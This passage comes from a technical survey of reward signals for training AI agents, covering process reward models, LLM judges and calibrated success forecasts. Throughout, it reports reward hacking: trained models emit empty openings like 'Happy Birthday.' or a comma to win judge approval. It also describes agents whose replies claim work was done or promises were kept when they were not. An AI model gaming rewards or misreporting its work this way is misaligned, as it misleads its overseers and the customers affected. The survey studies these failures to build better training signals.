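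The same conflict affects the first of two remedies from Xie and colleagues. They have a language model check whether each successful continuation corrected the step under test, and if it did, they count the continuation as a failure. Even then, the labels agreed with human labels on only 67–71% of steps. This correction also discards real successes that a forecaster should count.

Their second remedy deals with the remaining noise during training. They train a model on the labels and compare its scores with them. Where the two differ by more than a set threshold, they replace the label with the score, then retrain on the revised labels and repeat. This assumes that a large disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than a bad score, which is why they filter the labels first.

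On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors, the F1 score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the first remedy and 57.4 with both. Accuracy in choosing among eight answers rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then 75.9%, barely above the 75.8% that a majority vote achieved on the same problems.

Ma and colleagues kept the soft label but varied the number of continuations per step, which earlier methods fixed at 16. Their method, Adaptive Monte Carlo Search (AMCS), starts with six per step. It groups them by length and by how confident the completer was in its words, then samples more from the groups whose success rates are least certain, up to 32 in total. Steps with estimated success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 continuations on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven.

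This spreads the error more evenly. With 16 continuations each, the standard error is 0.125 for a step with a true success chance of 0.5 and 0.075 for one with a chance of 0.1. With 20 continuations for the first step and seven for the second, five fewer in total, it is about 0.11 for both. However, a step with a 0.1 chance fails all of its first six continuations 53% of the time, and may then look hopeless.

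Ma and colleagues used the scores to guide several models through mathematics problems. The model GLM-4-9B solved 77.8% of MATH500 when they used the scores to choose among its answers, but they also took training problems from MATH500, so the other benchmarks are better evidence. On Olympiad-Bench, the same model solved 20.3% of problems when AMCS scores guided a search that kept the most promising partial solutions, and 19.6% with the best of the older scores.

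### Scores for an agent's actions

Unlike most steps in mathematics, an agent's action is often neither right nor wrong. An agent that clicks the wrong link on a website can press the back button, and an agent may have to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts *promise* and *progress* instead of correctness. Promise is the chance of eventually succeeding after an action, and progress is how much the action changed that chance.

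One model learns both. Its loss for a step is

loss = ½(rₜ − yₜ)² + β[(rₜ − rₜ₋₁) − (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)]²,

where β sets the weight of progress and was 1 in their experiments. Suppose the labels before and after the refund in the support example are 0.50 and 0.70. A model that returns 0.60 and 0.60 is wrong by 0.10 each time and also misses the improvement. A model that returns 0.60 and 0.80 is wrong by just as much each time but gets the improvement exactly right, so the second term of its loss is zero. For an agent that has to choose between actions, the second model is the more useful one.

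Xi and colleagues also avoid sampling continuations from every step. They collect 16 complete rollouts for each task and label each step using the final result and the model's own forecasts for later steps of the same rollout. This is a form of *temporal-difference learning*, in which later forecasts help correct earlier ones. In their comparison, sampling continuations to produce the labels took 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and gave worse results. Some of the differences were small. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate when choosing among 64 attempts was 74% with their method and 72% with continuations, a difference of two test tasks.

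The advantage over other kinds of scores was clearer. With a wide search on WebShop, a 3-billion-parameter agent succeeded 76% of the time using AgentPRM's scores, 54.5% using scores that estimated only promise, and 57% using scores for complete rollouts. Widening the search could also lower the success rate, because it gives the agent more chances to find attempts that the predictor overrates. With scores for complete rollouts, the success rate of a half-billion-parameter agent fell from 19.5% with a narrow search to 8% with a wide one.

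### Using step scores as the reward

Most results so far come from ranking a fixed agent's attempts. Training is a harder test of a predictor, because the agent learns to produce whatever scores well.

The first results came from Wang and colleagues, who rewarded the language model Mistral-7B with the score for each step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH. A reward at the end of each solution raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%. But that reward also came from a learned predictor, not from checking the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that step scores are better than observed rewards.

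Jiao and colleagues compared training on checked answers alone with training that also used step scores. They first trained a model on pairs of solutions to logic questions, with one right and one wrong solution in each pair. They then added pairs in which both solutions were right but one had better step scores. Accuracy on LogiQA-v2, a logic benchmark, was 53.1% without the extra pairs and 55.5% with them. After a second round of training, the difference shrank to 0.6 points. The DeepSeek-R1 paper, which introduced a reasoning model in 2025, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

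Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, investigated why training on step scores fails. When the reward for a solution was the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at update 25. The process reward model gave high scores to opening steps that planned a solution and lower scores to steps that carried it out, and the model being trained learned to plan without solving anything. By update 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Noise from sampled continuations can't explain this failure, because the process reward model learned from the human labels in PRM800K.

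They replaced the sum of step scores with the minimum. The worst step and every step before it receive the worst step's score, and later steps receive 0. Suppose a plan scores 0.9, a wrong calculation −0.6 and the conclusion 0.2. Under summation, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones, so the plan receives 0.5 and becomes more likely even though the solution failed. With the minimum, the plan and the calculation both receive −0.6 and the conclusion receives 0.

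With this change, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on step scores alone did about as well as one trained on checked answers. The five benchmark scores average 48.3 for both models, although the paper reports an average of 49.3 for the one trained on step scores. On one of the benchmarks, training on step scores reached the same accuracy with about 30% as many updates.

At about update 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the step scores kept rising. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The process reward model gave these openings high scores because it scores each step from left to right, with no information about whether another step follows. The same thing happened in every run that used step scores alone.

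When Cheng and colleagues added observed rewards for matching the known answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3. Almost all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Two other models also improved by two or three points on average with the known answers added.

Checking solutions against known answers doesn't prevent every failure. In another run, Cheng and colleagues gave the step scores twice the weight. Around update 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The program that checked the answers accepted these solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

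Taking the minimum works when each score measures the quality of one step, because one wrong step spoils a proof. It may not suit scores that come from continuations, because those scores are forecasts, which can fall and recover. The support agent's forecast dropped to 0.60 when the agent asked for an invoice and rose to 0.90 after the apology, and a reward based on the minimum would give the apology no credit. A developer with forecasts would do better to reward the changes between them, as AgentPRM's progress scores allow. In an experiment by Xi and colleagues with two simulated environments, agents trained on AgentPRM's scores improved more steadily than those trained on the other learned scores.

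### Results that arrive too late to label a step

Labelling steps from continuations requires a result as soon as each continuation ends. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the reference answer. In WebShop, the simulator immediately reports whether the agent bought the right product. In SMB Bench, the simulated wholesaler can be restarted from a saved morning to run another continuation.

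The company with the support agent can do none of this. To label a ten-step conversation at K = 8, it would need to return the same customer to each of ten points, eight times each, and then wait 90 days for the 80 results. The labels that Xi and colleagues use don't require returning to earlier points, so the company could compute them from old conversations whose outcomes it already knows. But it would still have to wait 90 days to label new conversations.

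The company could instead end each continuation with an estimate from its renewal predictor. The step scores would then forecast that estimate. If a reply can make the predictor wrongly predict a renewal, every step that leads towards such a reply will get a good label.

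## Language models that judge whether work will succeed

To build its renewal predictor, the company could show a language model the conversation and ask, "Will this customer still be subscribed in 90 days? Answer Yes or No." A language model that reasons in text about a piece of work and then gives a verdict is called a *generative verifier*. Researchers developed these verifiers to check answers to mathematics problems, not to predict what customers will do.

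### From a verdict to a reward

Older verifiers were classifiers: language models with an extra output that returned a single number. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, had the model answer in words instead. They asked it whether a solution was correct and used the probability that its next token was "Yes" as the score. If the model first writes out its reasoning, the score depends on what it happens to write. They therefore sampled the reasoning K times and averaged:

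score = (1/K) × Σ P("Yes" | problem, solution, reasoning k),

with K = 32. In the support example, four samples might give the customer a 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 chance of staying, the last because the model dwelt on her earlier complaints. The average, 0.70, becomes the draft's reward. Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes that appear in some samples, but not of those that appear in all of them.

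The verifier learns from solutions labelled right or wrong. To teach it to reason, Zhang and colleagues had another language model critique the solutions by comparing them with a correct one, and kept the critiques that reached the right verdict. When the model wasn't shown a correct solution, many of the critiques they kept were poor, because guessing gives the right verdict half the time.

In one test, a solution gave the total price of two streaming services as $8, although they cost $10 each with 20% off. A classifier gave the solution a 0.999 chance of being correct. The generative verifier recalculated the total as $16 and gave the solution a 0.0015 chance of being correct. When a verifier with 9 billion parameters chose among solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of school math problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

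Those gains came from choosing among finished answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used a verifier's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning, in fields beyond mathematics and code. The verifier compares each answer with a reference answer, and was trained to do so without written critiques. Other developers prompt an existing model instead of training a verifier, which is called *LLM-as-a-judge*.

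### Checking work and forecasting its effects

A language model can use the same prompt format to judge "Did the agent refund the right amount?" and "Will the customer still subscribe in 90 days?", giving a probability of "Yes" for each. The first question has an answer as soon as the rollout ends, and a judge with access to the payment records can be nearly certain of it. The conversation doesn't determine the answer to the second, so even a perfect forecaster would give many customers an intermediate probability, such as 0.7.

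A high score from a judge that was never trained on renewals may therefore mean only that the reply looks correct and polite. Even when a judge only checks correctness, its probabilities may not match real frequencies. Training the judge on past renewals makes its score an estimate of the chance that the customer will renew. But the filter that Zhang and colleagues applied to critiques suits forecasts less well. If a customer with a 0.9 chance of staying leaves, the filter discards the sound reasoning that predicted she would stay and keeps any critique that predicted she would leave.

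### Judging web and office tasks

*Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, a pipeline in which language models generate tasks for 150,000 websites, attempt them and judge the attempts. The judge receives the task, the agent's actions and the text of the last web page, then outputs the probability that the agent finished the task. The researchers tested the judge against their own hand labels for attempts on 100 sites. GPT-4o's judgments matched the labels 82.6% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B's matched 81.7% of the time.

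When Llama stated a probability of exactly 0 or 1, its accuracy rose to 93.1%. It approved 82% of the successful attempts in this group, and 87% of the attempts it approved had succeeded. About 23% of the attempts in this group must therefore have been successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right about 77% of the time.

Trabucco and colleagues used the verdicts to select examples for an agent to imitate, not as a reward. About one in eight approved attempts had failed. Each of these only adds a bad example to the training data, whereas rewarding the agent for it would encourage more attempts like it.

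The last page often doesn't show whether the agent did the work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the judge gather its own evidence on 516 attempts at 155 tasks. For file, database and office tasks, the agent's actions are replayed so that the judge can open the resulting files or query the database. For research tasks, the judge can search the web. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of the share of approved attempts that had succeeded and the share of successful attempts that the judge approved.

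| Task | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web research | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Slides | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
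| All tasks | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools helped on every kind of task, but the scores are less impressive than they look. A judge that approves every attempt scores 66.7 if half the attempts are successes. About half of the file and database attempts were successes, and GPT-5 mini with tools scored barely above 66.7 on these tasks.

A stronger model can partly make up for missing tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, while GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Allowing the judge more rounds of inspection helped more consistently than longer reasoning did.

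### Faults that leave the reply unchanged

The support agent's judge may get even less information than InSTA's. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where the correct procedure has six steps, including checking that the customer is eligible before issuing a refund. The dataset has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by introducing one fault into a correct run. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the original run.

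A judge with 14 billion parameters that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It had detected nothing, because it flagged the clean originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends measuring

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged,

which was zero here. When he showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 runs and none of the 100 clean ones.

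If the reply-only judge's score were used as the reward, two identical replies would earn the same reward whether or not the agent had checked eligibility, so training would not encourage the agent to check. Equal scores may be correct for a renewal forecast, since a customer who was owed a refund and received it is no more likely to leave if the agent skipped a check she never saw. But in 75 of the runs, the agent refunded the whole order while its reply named the smaller authorised amount. The extra refund may make the customer more willing to stay, but it also loses the company money, and a predictor that reads only the reply misses both effects.

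The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, paired discrimination on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The judge still caught every improper refund but missed 44 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. Telling a judge what to inspect, as a *rubric* does at greater length, can therefore fix some failures when the judge can see the evidence.

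The step-checking judge was still lenient towards invented promises. In another 50 runs, Mohammadi added a false sentence to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge caught one wording, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three wordings only once in 42 runs. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. Taking a majority of three verdicts tripled the cost without a measurable gain.

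Group-relative training cancels out a judge's leniency if it applies equally to every draft, but if the judge is more lenient towards one kind of falsehood, the agent learns to use that kind. A developer could add a separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool records, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

The perfect score on the 200 faults also won't hold in ordinary use. Mohammadi had a language model run the desk for 60 conversations, and simple rules found faults in 13 of them. The step-checking judge caught six of these. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, taken no further action, and written a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved.

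### Empty phrases that win approval

Some judges approve answers that contain no work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the reference answer to every question and only had to check whether the agent's answer matched it. The agent learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", much as the model trained by Cheng and colleagues learned to write "Happy Birthday."

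They then tried ten empty answers on a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B approved "Let's solve this problem step by step" 70.5% of the time. The most successful empty answer got approval from GPT-4o in 28.9% of cases and from Claude 4 in 4.1%. Llama 3 70B approved a lone comma 79.7% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues addressed this with more training data. They had a model answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it as incorrect. They added these sentences to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained new judges. On the same questions, the judge with 7 billion parameters approved none of the ten empty answers, and its verdicts on real answers still closely matched people's.

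The larger of the two new judges, with 32 billion parameters, still approved a comma as an answer 5.1% of the time on a harder set of questions. An agent that solves fewer than 5% of such questions would get more reward by answering with a comma than by trying to solve them.

Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a vote, didn't reliably help. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the answer with the reference, did help. A forecaster can't use this method because it has no reference answer.

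### Scoring code without running it

Software offers a way to train judges on results instead of opinions, because tests can show whether a *patch*, a set of changes to a program, works. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a judge to predict those results from the full record of an agent's attempt, without running the code. It answers YES or NO, and its score is

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

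Only 12.5% of the records fit into 32,000 tokens, so the judge reads up to 256,000. Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. When the judge chose among 32 attempts at each problem, the share solved rose to 74.6%.

For training, Shum and colleagues added the score to the test result:

- 1 + score if the patch passes the tests
- score if it fails
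- score − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish.

A failing patch can't get a higher reward than a passing one, however highly the judge scores it. The judge's score distinguishes between patches with the same test result. An agent trained this way solved 54.8% of the problems, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone, a difference of 15 problems. On four other benchmarks, training on the judge's scores alone did about as well as training on tests alone.

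A judge that is good at choosing the best attempt can still be a poor reward for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early judges that were almost equally helpful for choosing among attempts, with improvements of 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. Choosing uses only the top score, whereas training uses all of them, and the judge that failed in training was much worse at distinguishing passing attempts from failing ones. Its probability of scoring a random passing attempt above a random failing one was 0.095 lower.

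That chance was 0.77 for the finished SWE-RM judge on Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts. The figure pools attempts at all 500 problems, so a judge can raise it by recognising easy problems. That ability doesn't help in group-relative training, which compares attempts at the same problem.

### Passing tests and getting merged

A judge trained on test results also learns the tests' mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. Tests can also accept patches that no project would want.

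METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the second problem. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. They reviewed 296 patches that five language models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

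The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. Some rejections were about style, but others were for patches that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents had no chance to revise their work, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap between passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers may have changed since.

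InSTA, AJ-Bench, trajectory-judge and SWE-RM are all about checking finished work. METR's comparison comes closer to measuring whether the work succeeds in practice, but the maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, and a merged patch can still cause trouble months later. Better tools wouldn't resolve the disagreement between tests and maintainers, since a judge that predicted every test result correctly would still approve patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would reject. A rubric of the maintainers' standards might help. Training the judge on their decisions would be more direct, though the 68% figure shows how noisy those labels would be.

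The support company's renewal records already provide labels for the outcome it wants, but a judge would learn little from them about invented promises or empty replies, because the company's staff presumably seldom sent any. Zhao and colleagues could label their 20,000 truncated answers as wrong immediately, because an answer that stops after one sentence of preamble is wrong whatever the question. The company can't label an invented promise immediately, because it has to wait for the customer's decision to see how the promise affects renewal.

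## Calibration of forecasts of an agent's success

The support company can test its renewal predictor on old conversations because it knows which of those customers stayed. It can test for two properties, and a predictor can have either without the other. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the customers given a 0.8 chance of staying should stay. *Discrimination* means that the predictor ranks successes above failures, so customers who stayed should have higher forecasts than customers who left.

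### Ten forecasts

Suppose three predictors each give forecasts for the same ten customers, six of whom stay.

| Customers | What happened | Constant predictor | Sorting predictor | Pessimistic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Stayed | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | Left | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 6–7 | Stayed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 8–10 | Left | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The constant predictor is perfectly calibrated because it gives every customer a 0.6 probability of staying, and 60% stay. The sorting predictor is also perfectly calibrated, since four of the five customers given 0.8 stay, as do two of the five given 0.4. The pessimistic predictor ranks the customers in the same order as the sorting predictor, but its probabilities are far too low.

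The *Brier score* measures both properties at once. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the customer stayed and 0 if she left. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give the standard way to split it. Put all cases with the same forecast into one group, and let q be the share of successes in that group. Then

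Brier score = average of (p − q)² + average of q(1 − q).

The (p − q)² term is the calibration error. The q(1 − q) term is the uncertainty that remains within the groups, and it shrinks as the predictor gets better at separating successes from failures.

| | Constant | Sorting | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, (p − q)² | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Remaining uncertainty, q(1 − q) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
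| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For calibration, researchers often report the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups cases with similar forecasts and averages the absolute gap between each group's mean forecast and its success rate. The ECE is 0 for the constant and sorting predictors and 0.40 for the pessimistic one.

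### Which property training uses

The pessimistic predictor has the worst Brier score of the three, but it would train an agent much better than the constant predictor. Suppose the agent drafts four replies to the same customer. The constant predictor gives each draft 0.6, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. The sorting predictor might give 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. The pessimistic predictor would give 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. If the developer divides by the group's standard deviation, both sets of advantages become +1 and −1, and the sorting and pessimistic predictors train the agent identically.

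Training averages rewards over many rollouts, so when an action's results vary, the developer needs the differences between forecasts to be right as well as their order. Suppose a written apology always leaves the forecast at 0.5, while an offer to phone the customer takes it to 0.9 half the time and to 0.2 otherwise. The offer is better on average, at 0.55. A predictor that returned 0.6, 0.45 and 0.1 in place of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 would keep the order, but the offer would average 0.35 and lose to the apology at 0.45.

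Absolute probabilities also matter outside the group. A company that passes its least promising conversations to human staff is comparing different customers, so a predictor that is too pessimistic about one type of customer will send staff to the wrong people. If the company has the money to find out what really happened in only a few cases, it would learn most from the least predictable ones, where q(1 − q) is largest. The pessimistic predictor forecasts 0.3 for the first five customers and 0.1 for the last five, which makes the first five look less predictable. The true rates are 0.8 and 0.4, so the last five are actually less predictable.

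### An agent that forecasts its own success

The agent itself can serve as the predictor. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to state with every action how likely it was to complete the task. The tasks came from WebShop and two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and TextWorld (adventures). Every step took the final result of its rollout as its label, and the main reward for a stated confidence c was

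reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the rollout succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. A scoring rule with this property, under which only the true probability gets the best average score, is *strictly proper*. Many natural alternatives aren't. With a reward of 1 − |c − Y| and a true chance of 0.7, the agent would do best by claiming to be certain.

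Hathidara first trained the model on recorded rollouts, which raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. However, a step's position in the rollout also helps to predict the result. A predictor using only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. After Hathidara controlled for both variables, the trained model's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to 0.5.

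He then trained the agent as it played ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, but much of the drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful rollouts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, while a constant forecast of 0.057 would have scored 0.054.

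An agent can discriminate well because it recognises hard tasks or because it notices when an attempt is going badly. Hathidara separated the two by comparing confidence between tasks and then between attempts at the same task. Over the first three steps, the AUROC between tasks was 0.825 before training and between 0.848 and 0.897 afterwards, though only one of the four increases was statistically significant. Between attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.606 before and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, with no significant improvement. Comparing only steps with the same number, which also removes the effect of position, showed no significant improvement either. These same-task comparisons are imprecise, since only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

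Group-relative training depends on telling apart attempts at the same task, and that ability didn't improve. The results were more encouraging in TextWorld, where the AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, although the gain disappeared over the whole rollout.

If a developer used an agent's stated confidence as its reward, the agent would learn to claim 100% every time. Hathidara's reward avoids this by scoring the stated confidence against the observed outcome. If the reward instead comes from a separate predictor that the agent's training doesn't change, the agent can't raise it just by stating higher confidence.

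### Forecasts from a separate model

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a small logistic model to predict whether an agent's answer was right. Its inputs are 48 features of the rollout, including the number of steps and measures based on the probabilities the agent gave to its words, such as its uncertainty in the last step and how its certainty changed during the rollout. They tested the model on eight benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels matched those of human experts on 90–95% of a sample.

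| Benchmark | Source of the forecast | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Word probabilities in the last step | 0.424 | 0.614 |
| GPQA | The same, rescaled | 0.139 | 0.610 |
| GPQA | Calibrator trained on GPQA | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| GPQA | Calibrator trained on SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The agent's stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Calibrator trained on the same exam | 0.031 | 0.644 |
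| Humanity's Last Exam | Calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.504 | 0.645 |

Rescaling applies one formula to all the forecasts. On GPQA it removed two thirds of the calibration error but left the ranking almost unchanged, so it would do little for group-relative training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibrator mainly corrected extreme overconfidence, reducing the error from 0.656 to 0.031. Its ranking was only slightly better than that of the agent's stated confidence.

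Using the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes internally, can improve the ranking. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the rollout, and trained a linear probe, a simple separate model, to predict success from the averages. They tested three open coding models on 200 Bash, 1,014 SQL and 971 Python tasks, with up to ten turns per task. Programs checked the results.

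For the largest agent, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 on Bash, 0.84 on SQL and 0.71 on Python. The calibrator from Zhang and colleagues reached 0.74, 0.74 and 0.66. Another method, which tracked how the activations shifted during a rollout, did better than the probe for one agent on Bash. Either the probe or this method had the best AUROC and the best Brier score in all nine combinations of agent and task type.

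The weakest method in the comparison, a rescaled average of the agent's word probabilities, is close to a constant predictor. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python, it had a calibration error of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52. The probe had a larger calibration error, 0.040, but an AUROC of 0.78. Mammen and colleagues used a single rollout per task, so their figures can't show how much of the probe's ability to tell successes from failures comes from recognising hard tasks.

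Developers who want a reward at every step also need good forecasts before the rollout ends. For this, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use the *sequential Brier score*, which compares the forecast at a given moment with the final result. The forecast that minimises it is the chance of success given everything that has happened so far, which is also what a critic tries to estimate. They therefore trained a separate network by temporal-difference learning, the approach AgentPRM also uses. For a rollout of T steps, the loss is

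loss = Σ (pₜ − pₜ₊₁)² + (p_T − Y)²,

where the sum runs over all steps but the last and training treats the next forecast as a fixed target. In the support example, training would pull the initial forecast of 0.50 towards the 0.70 that followed the refund, and only the last forecast towards what the customer did on day 90.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested this on robots that follow written instructions, and compared it with training the same network directly on final results. On simulated tasks the predictor hadn't seen, the sequential Brier score for the robot-control model π0 improved from 0.172 to 0.097, and AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.83. On a real robot arm, the Brier score improved from 0.288 to 0.215. The network trained directly on final results did worse on that arm than a constant forecast of 0.5, the success rate of the recorded attempts, which would have scored 0.25.

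A better Brier score didn't always come with a better ranking. For OpenVLA, another control model, the score improved from 0.255 to 0.218 while AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.65. A developer who picks a predictor by its Brier score could therefore get a worse reward. In a different test, the researchers gave the predictor OpenVLA's action probabilities and used its forecasts to choose among ten possible actions at each step. The robot succeeded 55% of the time on three unseen tasks, compared with 50% when the predictor had learned directly from final results.

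### Training forecasters on world events

Whether a customer renews depends on many things that never appear in the rollout, such as the customer's budget or a competitor's prices. In that respect, renewals resemble the events that professional forecasters predict, and developers have also trained language models to predict such events.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and 100,000 generated questions. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability p that the answer would be yes. Its reward was −(p − y)², the negative of the Brier score, where y was 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if no. The questions were in chronological order, and the model saw each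 one only once because on a second pass it would have remembered the outcome.

On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and the market price at the same moment scored 0.151. The model's calibration error fell from 0.089 before training to 0.062 after, while the market's was 0.043.

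Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation trained the model to exaggerate its forecasts. Suppose an event has a 0.8 chance of happening, and two rollouts forecast 0.8 and 1.0. If the event happens, the forecast of 1.0 scores 0.04 higher (0 against −0.04). If it doesn't happen, the forecast of 1.0 scores 0.36 lower (−1 against −0.64). The forecast of 0.8 therefore scores higher on average, as it should under a proper scoring rule. But after the division, the higher-scoring forecast always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap between their scores. The forecast of 1.0 scores higher 80% of the time, so training favors it.

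This matches what Turtel and colleagues saw. With the division and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many of those were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts fell in those ranges.

Their model used only the headlines in its prompt. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a larger model to search for evidence, with one minus the Brier score as its reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions, so it has to wait for each event. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) avoids the wait by treating the current market price as the truth. Its small models reportedly beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a forecaster trained on another forecast also learns that forecast's mistakes. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls for comparing training with a proper scoring rule to adding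 a separate calibrator, with the same data and computing budget for both.

### Language models and human forecasters in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as expert humans. In a tournament described in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still placed above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points per question. In September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times).

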